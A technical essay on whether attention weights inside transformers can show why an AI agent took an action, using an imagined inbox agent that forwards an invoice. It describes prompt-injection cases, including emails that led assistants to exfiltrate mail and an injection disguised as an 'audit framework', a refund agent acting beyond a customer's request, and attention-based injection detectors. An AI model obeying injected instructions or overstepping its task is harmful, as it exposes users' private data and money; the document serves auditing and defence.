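# Attention patterns as runtime evidence of why an AI agent acted

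## What attention is, and what would count as evidence of why an agent acted

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. When it is connected to tools, such as an email client or a payment system, it becomes an AI agent, and some of what it writes causes actions outside the text. Most current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. Every time a transformer produces a word, it computes attention weights, numbers that set how much each of its parts draws on each earlier position. Anyone with access to the model's internals can save these weights when the agent acts. Whether they show why it acted depends largely on what "why" means.

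Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. The agent opens the unread messages in turn. One comes from an address the user does not recognise, and after reading it the agent forwards an invoice to that address, then finishes the summary. The user later finds the invoice in the sent folder and wants to know why the agent sent it. Call this the invoice case.

Something similar has happened to a commercial product, the email assistant Superhuman AI. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the assistant was asked to summarise recent mail, one untrusted email in the inbox caused it to send content from dozens of other messages to an attacker's online form. Some of those messages were financial, legal or medical. The company has since fixed the flaw.

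In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions for the agent in material it reads. The text need not look like an attack. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that got past a detector because it was written as a firm's routine procedure for new staff, with an "audit framework" that required sending all messages to an outside site. The invoice case might not be an attack at all, since the unknown sender could be the user's new bookkeeper rather than a thief.

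### From a request to a tool call

An AI agent consists of a model and software that calls it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow the same outline. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that.

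He and colleagues write the same loop as two formulas. At step $t$ the context is

$$H_t = (T_u,\; A_{1:t-1},\; O_{1:t-1}),$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ the agent's earlier actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ the results that came back. The next action is a random draw from the probabilities the model assigns given that context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The context, in other words, is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token, its own earlier output included. When the agent forwards the invoice, the user's request and the stranger's email are both stretches of one long sequence.

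Labels in the sequence mark who wrote what. In Bolin's account, each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority). But the labels are also text, and the model gives them weight only because it has learned to, and does so imperfectly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The agency therefore doubts that anyone will fully eliminate prompt injection.

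A tool call is a run of tokens, which the model predicts one at a time. In the invoice case, the model produced the name of the forwarding tool when it could have continued summarising. It then produced the invoice's file name and, a few characters at a time, the stranger's address. Each prediction has its own probabilities and attention weights, and the predictions may have different origins, so the action has no single source unless we specify which part of the call we mean. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent chose the cancelling tool, while the booking number comes from the customer's first request.

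### Inside a transformer layer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer adds to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel where each component takes its input and adds its output, so any later component can use what an earlier one added.

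A layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a feedforward block, which then transforms the information at each position separately. The heads work in parallel, and each has its own learned matrices, so one head may match a pronoun to a name while another copies a repeated string.

Take a single head, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ as the layer receives it. The head multiplies $x_j$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. To update position $i$, it compares the query there with the key at every position up to and including $i$. A close match gives a high score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

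$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. These shares are the attention weights. Three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each scaled by its weight:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\, W_O .$$

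The matrix $W_O$ only converts the result back into the format of the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the layer adds the sum of its heads' outputs to the residual stream, and also adds the output of the feedforward block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns those scores into probabilities, which the model uses to choose the next token.

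The attention pattern, the full set of weights for a given text, is a real part of the computation. Attention is also the only way one position can affect another. If no head at any later position had put any weight on the stranger's email, its content could not have shaped the tool call. But softmax never returns an exact zero, so every text in the context gets at least a tiny weight, and the interesting facts are about how much weight each text gets.

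The weights in the formula also leave a lot out. Each weight multiplies a value vector but does not reveal that vector's size, a limitation Ferrando and colleagues point out. Some positions, known as attention sinks, get large weights but usually contribute little. The feedforward blocks produce no attention weights. By the middle layers, a position no longer stands for just its own word. Bastings and Filippova (2020) object in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention weights describe one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other inputs. For example, a head that attends to the full stop at the end of the stranger's email may be picking up a summary of the whole message, and one that attends to the agent's own earlier note, "next, send the invoice", may be getting information from the email indirectly.

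### Four things "why" can mean

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that for an agent the question to ask is why it took this action now, given the other tools it could have used and what it had seen so far. That is a better question than "which words mattered?", but an answer to it could still be any of four claims:

1. Reading: the model drew on this text when it produced the action.
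2. Influence: this text changed the action, or how likely the action was.
3. Goal: the agent acted in order to bring this outcome about.
4. Entitlement: this source had the right to direct the action.

A picture of attention weights with the stranger's email highlighted in red is direct evidence, at most, that the agent read the email. A user who sees it will tend to go further without noticing, and conclude that the email caused the forwarding, that the agent was working for the stranger, and that the agent had been hijacked. Each of these inferences can be wrong.

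Influence has the clearest numerical form. Let $a$ be the recorded action, $H$ the context and $s$ a source, meaning any marked stretch of the context, such as one email or one sentence. The influence of $s$ is how much the probability of $a$ changes when someone intervenes on $s$, for instance by deleting it:

$$I(s) = \log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus s).$$

If deleting the stranger's email lowers the probability of the forwarding call from 0.60 to 0.03, the score is about 3.0. If deleting a newsletter lowers it from 0.60 to 0.59, the score is about 0.02. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form, sentence by sentence. Researchers can apply the same idea to parts of the model by removing them (ablation) or overwriting them with values from another run (activation patching).

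One of their examples shows why the question arises even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. A customer asks for an update on a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund. The customer is pleased and the log shows no error, so a search for errors would have missed the refund. The analysis traces the refund to a stored memory that refunds had earned high ratings in the past. The demonstration is small, consisting of eight agent runs built for the purpose.

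Suppose, in the invoice case, that the company's standing instructions already tell the agent to forward every new invoice to an outside bookkeeper, and that the bookkeeper also sends an email asking for the invoice. Attention heads draw heavily on the email as the model writes the call that forwards the invoice, but deleting the email leaves the call just as likely, because the standing instructions supply both the order and the address. The model read the email, but by this measure the email had no influence. Deleting only the standing instructions might also change nothing, if the email would have been enough. When two sources are each sufficient, removing them one at a time can therefore make both appear to have had no influence. Qian and colleagues partly guard against this by adding a second score, which measures how far a sentence supports the action on its own.

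*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful test for distinguishing influence from goal. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have left the garage alone if he had been going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. The car's destruction was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire even if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway.

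Suppose an agent forwards an invoice after reading an email which warns that the accounts cannot close until the missing invoice arrives. Deleting the email stops the forwarding, so the email clearly influenced the action. But if the agent still forwards the invoice after being told that the addressee already has it, getting the document to that person was not the aim. The agent may have been clearing every request in the inbox. What an agent intends also depends on what it believes. Ward and colleagues borrow a philosophers' example in which Louis, driving nervously to murder his uncle, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis causes the death he wanted, but he does not intend to kill his uncle at that moment. Similarly, an agent that wrongly assumes an address belongs to the user's bookkeeper may unintentionally send an invoice to a stranger.

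The test works on language models up to a point. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin, which suggests that it gave the first answer for the sake of getting help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had meant to teach the user bomb-making. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what the text was, or may have tipped the balance between being helpful and being harmless. With a language model, the only way to guarantee an outcome is usually to add text to the context, and that text has other effects, just as telling the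 agent that "the bookkeeper already has it" also tells it that there is a bookkeeper.

Entitlement is a separate claim, about permission. Suppose the agent passes Ward's test and acted to get the invoice to the sender because a line in the email told it to. The sender may still have had no permission to instruct it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists the company itself, developers and users as sources of instructions, and a stranger who writes to the user is not among them.

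Users can, however, delegate authority to a text. He and colleagues set aside the special case of a user who says "complete the to-do list in this file", because anyone who can edit the file then has the user's permission to direct the agent. Most delegation is narrower. A user who asks the agent to write to Alice if a web page is in English, and otherwise to Bob, has let the page determine which of the two the agent writes to, but has not let it direct the agent to write to Carol. In the invoice case, "summarise my inbox" gives the email no authority, whereas "summarise my inbox and send people what they ask for" gives it a great deal. The email could have the same influence on the agent under either request. Measurements inside the model cannot establish who owns an address or what the user agreed to.

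Influence and entitlement are connected in one practical respect, the choice of what to change. Deleting the whole email also removes the address, so even a properly authorised forwarding would fail. He and colleagues therefore weaken whatever in the outside text works as a command, keep its facts as far as they can, and check whether the agent still makes the call. The agent should still make the call if it rests on the user's request, but a call that rests on the email's commands should disappear or change.

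### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what influenced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

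The same mistake is easy to make in the invoice case, where a highlight can look sensible and still be misleading. Almost everyone would accept a highlight on "please forward the invoice", because a person would have reacted to that sentence. But if deleting the sentence doesn't change the probability of the call, the highlight was misleading. A highlight on a signature block or a stray heading looks like noise, but it might be right. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because someone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

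Asking the agent why it acted does not avoid this problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, sorts the links in an agent's record by origin: the surrounding software logs some directly, people or models infer others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest. A stated reason is a declared link, the weakest kind, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions. Investigators generally have to infer whether one step depended on another by replaying the run with something changed. Attention weights are measurements, as reliable as any entry in the log, but a claim such as "the email made the agent do it" is an inference from them.

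*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) argues that the way to test whether a step caused an outcome is to intervene, changing the step and checking whether the outcome changes. In its example, a support agent reads a message containing an injected demand and pays out a refund. The paper calls it a category error to blame the step that called the refund tool, because that step only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier.

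Interventions are the best standard available, but they are only a proxy, because nobody can observe a model's "true reasoning" and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, notes that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it calls validation an open problem. Some years earlier, Jacovi and Goldberg, who expected that no explanation would be strictly faithful, sensibly called for degrees of faithfulness, established for a particular model and task or even for a single input. By that standard, an attention record is faithful to the extent that the sources it ranks high are the ones that would have changed the action if they had been altered.

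Methods also aim at different kinds of correctness. Liu and colleagues score their system against human-checked labels of where in the visible history each part of an action came from. It picked the right source for 64.5% of questions, against 60.4% for the best large model they compared it with. They say explicitly that this traces the basis of an action in the written record and does not establish what caused it inside the acting model. That is enough for many audits, but an investigator who wants to know whether the email caused the forwarding needs causal evidence.

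### Runtime evidence, and when to trust it

Runtime evidence is evidence that is available when the agent acts, or that someone can recover afterwards from the log of that action. Attention weights appear to qualify, because the model has to compute them anyway, and anyone with the model and the exact tokens can rerun the text and get nearly the same numbers. Unless someone checks the evidence before the agent acts, for example before it sends an email, the evidence can only help explain the action, not stop it.

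In practice the log may not be enough. Bolin reports that Codex normally keeps each prompt intact at the start of the next, which would let an investigator reconstruct every earlier context. But when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item only OpenAI's servers can interpret. The model's reasoning is also returned in encrypted form, with a readable summary. If the agent in the invoice case worked this way, the user might no longer be able to inspect the text it was reading when it chose the forwarding tool. He et al. add that many agents run on proprietary models whose operators see only inputs and outputs, so only the model's developer can examine the attention weights.

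Trustworthy evidence must be accurate, meaning that it agrees with measured influence. It must also be stable, so that a method that works on one model and one kind of task does not fail unnoticed on another, and it must be hard to falsify. Bastings and Filippova observe that studies of attention seldom specify who an explanation is for, and that the implied reader is usually a developer debugging a model. Developers can accept a method that is easy to fool because nobody is trying to fool it, but the user with the missing invoice may be facing a sender who wrote the email with the agent's defences in mind.

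A record can also be falsified after it is made. Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that are merely logged from tamper-evident traces, in which later changes show, and from attested ones. They found no report of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. A trace without these protections is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it, and in a dispute over a forwarded invoice, that may well be the company whose agent sent it.

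## Taking the attention record: positions, heads and cost

Suppose the company in the invoice case kept an accurate log, and an investigator has both the log and the model. Running the logged text through the model again produces far more attention weights than anyone can read. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and over a context of 2,048 tokens each head computes about 2.1 million weights, or about 2.1 billion in total. The investigator wants one number each for the stranger's email, the user's request and the standing instructions. Reducing the weights to these three numbers takes several choices, and any of them can change which source ranks highest.

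### One number per source

The usual summary adds up the weights that land on a source. Let $s$ be the token positions the source occupies and $Q$ the positions from which the investigator reads. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the attention mass on the source is

$$M_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in s} a^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}.$$

The inner sum is the share of the head's attention that goes to the source at one reading position, and the outer sum averages that share over all the reading positions. If there are two reading positions and a head gives the email 0.30 at one and 0.10 at the other, the mass is 0.20. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses this formula and keeps a separate figure for each head. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) also averages over heads and layers.

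A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a source can receive more weight only if other text receives less. Some of the weight always goes to text that nobody would list as a source, such as formatting markers and the tool call's own earlier tokens.

### Which positions to read

The attention weights at each position help predict the next token, so to learn why the agent chose the forwarding tool, the investigator should read the weights at the last token before the tool's name. The weights that helped predict the stranger's address are at later positions, just before each token of the address.

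Many researchers read attention from the tokens of the finished call instead, which tends to give a clearer signal. Chen gave models a request and several tools, only one of which fitted the request, then measured how much more attention the right tool's description received than the other descriptions did on average. This margin should be larger when the model chooses correctly. Chen scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random success has a larger margin than a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On synthetic tasks, the margin scored 0.751 when read from the model's answer and 0.603 when read from the last token of the prompt. On tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which have more realistic tool descriptions, the scores were 0.893 and 0.787.

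The higher figures could partly reflect copying, because a head that copies a tool's name attends to that tool's description while the model writes the name, whatever led to the choice. Chen tested this by leaving the name's tokens out of both the reading positions and the descriptions. The score fell only from 0.893 to 0.877, so copying explains little of the result. But a reading from the finished call is still taken after the choice, and it mixes the causes of the choice with its consequences. This remains true even if software holds the call back until a monitor has checked the record.

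The earlier reading, the margin at the last prompt token, is least reliable in the setting closest to real agent work. When Chen ran scripted multi-step airline tasks, it scored 0.48 on one model and 0.73 on another.

Choosing a position is even harder when an agent reasons in writing before it acts. The inbox agent may have decided to send the invoice in a note several hundred tokens before the call. The attention weights at the last token before the tool's name would then fall mostly on that note. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) read the weights at the first token of each block of reasoning. An investigator can read the weights at both positions, since a single pass over the full text yields them at every position. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the pass gives the same weights at the note as if the text had ended there.

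### Which heads to read

Averaging over all the heads is simple and avoids cherry-picking, but it can hide a signal that only a few heads carry. If one head out of 1,024 puts 0.9 of its attention on the stranger's address and the others put none there, the average is less than 0.001.

Heads in the same model can differ widely in what they attend to and how much they contribute to an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show the attention of three heads in Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, as it answers a question about an American football match. The model writes that a kicker scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to exactly those three numbers in the match report, while the other two heads attend to apparently unrelated words. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head contributed to the correct answer when a model had to find a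 fact in a long text. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many contributed almost nothing.

The alternative is to choose heads in advance, or to learn how much to trust each one, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. A list of useful heads for one model does not carry over to another. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared an attention feature used to detect false statements in two models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which each have 32 layers of 32 heads. Across the 1,024 pairs of matching heads, the feature's values in the two models were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.04). At layer 30, head 13, the feature was near its maximum in one model and near zero in the other.

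With a thousand heads to choose from, an investigator who already suspects the email will almost certainly find one that attends strongly to it, and someone defending the sender could find one that does not. A head's attention is credible evidence only if the investigator chose that head before looking at the disputed action, preferably using other cases where the influential source was known.

### Marking where a source begins and ends

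The investigator has to convert every source into a list of token positions. Chen searches the prompt for the text of each tool description, then uses the tokenizer's map from characters to tokens to get its positions. Zhang and colleagues split an agent's history at the markers that separate its parts and label each part as system text, user text, reasoning, tool call or tool result. Text searches can go wrong when a passage appears twice, such as when the agent has quoted the stranger's email in its notes. The investigator must then decide whether the quotation counts as part of the email.

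An error of one token can matter. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found two such errors in the published code of Attention Tracker, which detects prompt injection by comparing attention to the user's instruction with attention to outside data. For most models, the formatted prompt already began with a start-of-text marker. The tokenizer's default setting added a second one, so every later token was one place further along than the code assumed. The same default made the code count the instruction and the data as one token longer each than they were. The counting error affected all five models tested, and the shift affected all but one. Turning the setting off in three places fixed both errors.

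A shift like this drops the last token of a source and adds the token just before it. Suppose "summarise my inbox" receives 0.05 of a head's attention, and the marker in front of it is an attention sink that receives 0.30. The measured attention on the request would then be about seven times the true value. Kawasaki and Lee's corrected code gave results on short prompts comparable to the published ones, so the damage in this instance was limited. The investigator can easily catch such errors by turning each list of positions back into text and reading it.

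Length is harder to deal with, because no correction suits every case. Suppose a 3,000-token newsletter receives an average weight of 0.0001 per token and the stranger's 60-token email receives 0.002. The totals are 0.30 and 0.12, so a sum ranks the newsletter first, but the mean per token is twenty times higher for the email. Summing favors long documents, while averaging hides a decisive sentence in a long document because the padding around it lowers the mean.

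In search agents, total attention and attention per token can differ widely. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, tool results made up over 85% of the text but received only 25.6% of the attention, while the agent's own reasoning received 53.7%. A quarter of the attention is not negligible, but per token the reasoning received roughly ten times as much as the tool results, or more. An investigator should report the total together with the source's length, and treat a ranking as unsettled if it depends on which measure is used.

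### Why the weights are often missing

A model may not keep the attention weights it computes. FlashAttention, a widely used fast method, computes the weights in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to a running total and discards the block, so the full table of weights is never in memory. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for extracting a model's internal values as it runs. The library could capture queries, keys and values, but it could not capture attention weights unless someone rewrote the fast attention code.

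The software that serves models adds another barrier. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, cannot expose attention weights, as Chen states. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that gets round this limit by saving the queries and keys of chosen heads and recomputing their weights afterwards. The paper's example configuration lists 41 heads of an IBM model and keeps the query only for the last token. With a closed model, only the provider can install such a plug-in.

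Some newer models have fewer weights to record in the first place. In the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models that Zhang and colleagues examined, only every fourth layer uses ordinary attention, which makes 8 layers out of 32 in the smaller models and 10 out of 40 in the largest. The other layers use linear attention, which carries a running summary $S$ forward through the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. In its simplest form, with $\phi$ a fixed transformation of queries and keys,

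$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top, \qquad \text{output}_i = S_i\,\phi(q_i).$$

Multiplying this out gives each earlier token $j$ a coefficient, $\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_i)$, which looks like an attention weight. But *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that linear attention doesn't rescale the weights for each query, so the coefficients need not sum to 1. Newer versions also erase parts of the summary and let old information fade, so what remains of the stranger's email depends on all the text that came after it.

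In a hybrid model, the attention weights do not cover every route from one position to another, so information from the email could reach the tool call through layers that produce no attention weights. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers in such models build the query, and the ordinary attention layers use it to look something up. A record from the ordinary layers might therefore show the model fetching the stranger's address without showing which text led it to look for an address. The attention shares that Zhang and colleagues report have the same limit because they cover a quarter of each model's layers.

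### Memory and speed

Kawasaki and Lee found that keeping every attention weight raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. The number of weights grows with the square of the input length, so an agent's context ten times as long would need roughly 790 GB for the weights alone. Kawasaki and Lee's detectors use only the weights at the final token, so most of that memory would be wasted. For a model with 1,024 heads and an input of 2,048 tokens, the final token's weights come to about 2 million numbers, or 4 MB at two bytes each.

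Recomputing only the needed attention weights takes much less computing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B on a single graphics processor in less than half the time of one forward pass (one run of the text through the model). But they started from the model's saved internal vectors. An investigator who has only the text must first run a forward pass.

Live monitoring can also add little to generation time, because a model generating text adds only one new set of attention weights per head for each token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' monitor added 6% to 8% to the generation time of Llama-2-13B, mostly for extracting and organising the weights, though they timed it on a single example. Yu and colleagues report overheads of 0.4% to 6.8% for batch jobs and about 6% for a moderately busy online service, but their library captures internal values other than attention weights.

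Research tools can add far more delay. *OrigaMI* (2026) reports that two common ones, NNsight and TransformerLens, increase the average delay between tokens by 154% and 443%. Those figures are for altering a single layer rather than reading one, but the delay comes from how the tools run the model. They switch off an optimisation that launches many operations on the graphics processor at once.

When a model produces internal data faster than the hardware can move it off the graphics processor, the library of Yu and colleagues can either slow the model down or drop some requests from the record, which leaves gaps, probably at the busiest times. Capturing queries and keys can also change the model's output very slightly in 16-bit arithmetic, because the software has to round values it would otherwise keep at higher precision. Yu and colleagues found no difference in 32-bit arithmetic.

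### What the log must hold

An operator does not need to save attention weights if someone can recompute them from the log. For that, the log must contain the exact sequence of token numbers, including formatting markers and the agent's own output. The doubled marker in Attention Tracker's code shows why text alone is not enough. The log must also identify the exact version of the model, including any later fine-tuning or compression, and the arithmetic precision it used. The log should also mark which source each token came from, while the software that assembled the prompt still has that information. It does not need the random numbers used to sample the agent's output, because the investigator feeds the recorded output back in instead of generating it again.

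The sequence has to be the one the model received at that step, which may differ from the full transcript. Zhang and colleagues note that many deployed agents replace old tool results with short placeholders to save space. In their experiments, only the five most recent results stayed visible. If the inbox agent worked this way and opened many messages after the stranger's email, that email may no longer have been in its context when it forwarded the invoice. An investigator who rebuilt the context from the full transcript would then measure attention to an email the model had not received at that step.

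Recomputing also requires that the model still exists. An operator who expects to retire the model can save the keys for the whole context and the queries at the positions that matter. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the keys of a 50,000-token context would take about 0.8 GB at two bytes per number, whereas the token IDs would fit in 0.2 MB.

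## Why a large attention weight can mean little influence

In the invoice case, the investigator now has attention weights for every source, but ranking the sources by weight can easily misjudge their influence. A large weight on a short value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and even a large weight on a long vector may not affect whether the agent forwards the invoice or keeps summarising.

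### One head, three rankings

This example uses invented numbers. A single head reads from the last position before the tool's name and divides its attention among the start-of-text token, the stranger's email and the user's request, treating each as one position. "Length" is the length of the value vector after the matrix $W_O$ maps it into the residual stream. "Alignment" is the cosine of the angle between that mapped vector and the direction that favours the word "forward". An alignment of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means the vector has no direct effect on that word.

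| Source | Weight | Length | Weight × length | Alignment | Push towards "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Stranger's email | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| User's request | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The start token ranks first by attention weight alone, and the email ranks first once we multiply each weight by the length of its vector. When we also account for the vectors' directions, the user's request supplies about 79% of the head's push towards "forward". An investigator who corrected only for length would blame the stranger's email for a push that came mostly from the user's request.

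### Short vectors and attention sinks

The correction for length replaces the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that the head adds, $\lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and tried it on BERT, an early Google language model that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads gave unusually large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. These tokens contributed little by the new measure. The more attention a head gave the separator, the shorter the separator's unweighted vector $v_j W_O$ tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the two factors tended to cancel.

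For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Within a typical head, vector lengths varied by about 22% around their mean. So in BERT, length would seldom outweigh a large difference in attention weight between two ordinary words, and correcting for length matters mainly for attention sinks.

Sinks exist because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no earlier text is relevant. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained small language models from scratch and found that they put the excess weight on the first token and shrink its value vector. In a model with 124 million parameters, the first token received 6% of all attention, and its value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. With 350 million parameters, the figures were 11% and 0.36.

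Wang then gave each head an extra slot that belongs to no token and always has a value of zero. The larger model put 53% of its attention there, and the first token's vector returned to normal length. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has such a slot built in and puts 34% to 48% of its attention there, so the recorded weights on the actual text sum to well under 1. If an investigator's software rescales them to sum to 1, every source will appear to have received more attention than it did.

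The gap between attention weight and influence is easy to see in models that take images as well as text. Such a model cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token, so people often read its attention weights as a map of where the model looked. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, recorded where small objects were in large photographs and asked ten of these models about the objects. They counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention. In seven models, sinks took a substantial part of the attention on the image. In four of those seven, the sinks took 29% to 77% of that attention, but the vectors they supplied were only 3% to 16% as long as the whole attention output.

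To check that these sinks did not matter, the researchers edited their keys so that queries no longer matched them, without changing their values. The attention went instead to the text sink, usually the first token of the prompt. Accuracy moved by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities of the first output token barely changed, but the attention map changed substantially. Before the edit, the most-attended patch was never on the object in question, although the models answered between half and three quarters of the questions correctly. After the edit, that patch was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model.

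They also redirected the sinks' attention to the rest of the image. In one model, this raised attention to the relevant object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed flat.

### Sinks that carry content

Sinks with the same pattern of weights can carry real content, so deleting every sink from the record could remove real influence. Some tools do something like this. MindGuard, a detector of hijacked tool calls, filters out sinks before it compares sources. In the other three models with sinks, all from Google's Gemma-4 family, the sinks took 0.62 to 0.80 of the attention on the image, and their vectors were 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the whole output. The ratio can exceed 1 because vectors from other positions partly cancel them. In the smallest Gemma-4 model, removing the sinks' contribution left an output almost at right angles to the original.

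Zhang, Martin and colleagues trace the difference to Gemma-4's sliding window. In most of the model's layers, a position can attend only to recent text, and the text sink was too far back to reach. When they shrank the images until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, 37% to 49% of the attention in those layers moved to the text before the image. An agent's context is often much longer than such a window, so in a model of this kind, a stretch of the stranger's email might receive the attention that would otherwise go to the start token. The investigator would then have to check whether the vectors for that stretch were short.

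Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, make a more general distinction between using a sink to do nothing and using one to broadcast the same vector to many positions. They prove that if a head gives nearly all its attention to one position and still outputs almost nothing, the value vector there must be short. If the sink gets at least 90% of the attention and the output is zero, its value vector can be at most a ninth as long as the longest one. They found both types of sink in DINOv2, a large image model. The do-nothing sinks had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. Setting those vectors to zero changed little, while doing the same to a broadcasting sink's vector substantially changed the model's final representation of the image.

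But replacing a broadcasting sink's vector with the corresponding one from a different image caused a much smaller change than replacing it with an ordinary vector. Most of what the sink broadcast was apparently the same for every image. A long vector can therefore be important to the computation and still carry little information about the specific input.

The start token of a language model is an extreme case. It can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows. In the seven models outside the Gemma-4 family, its attention weight was so large that its short vector, once weighted, was still 0.38 to 0.66 times as long as the output. Multiplying weight by vector length would therefore rank the start token high in these models, but an investigator comparing sources can safely set it aside.

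Other sinks are harder to recognise. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found tokens that behave normally for the first half of the network and then become sinks. In DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 of one text became sinks at layer 22. Such sinks can occur anywhere in the text, usually on uninformative tokens, and last from 2 to 22 layers. Several of the Qwen models had them, but Llama-3.1 and Phi-4 did not. A filter that drops only the first token will miss them, so a sink on a line break in the middle of the stranger's email would inflate the email's attention total.

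Deleting whatever gets the most attention is worse. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues tried this on the raw maps, it recovered less than half of the improvement from their key edit in three of the four models where the edit worked, and about two thirds in the fourth. In two of the models without strong sinks, about 85% of the patches above the threshold were on the object itself, so the filter removed the evidence. A similar filter could remove from the record an email that drove the agent's action.

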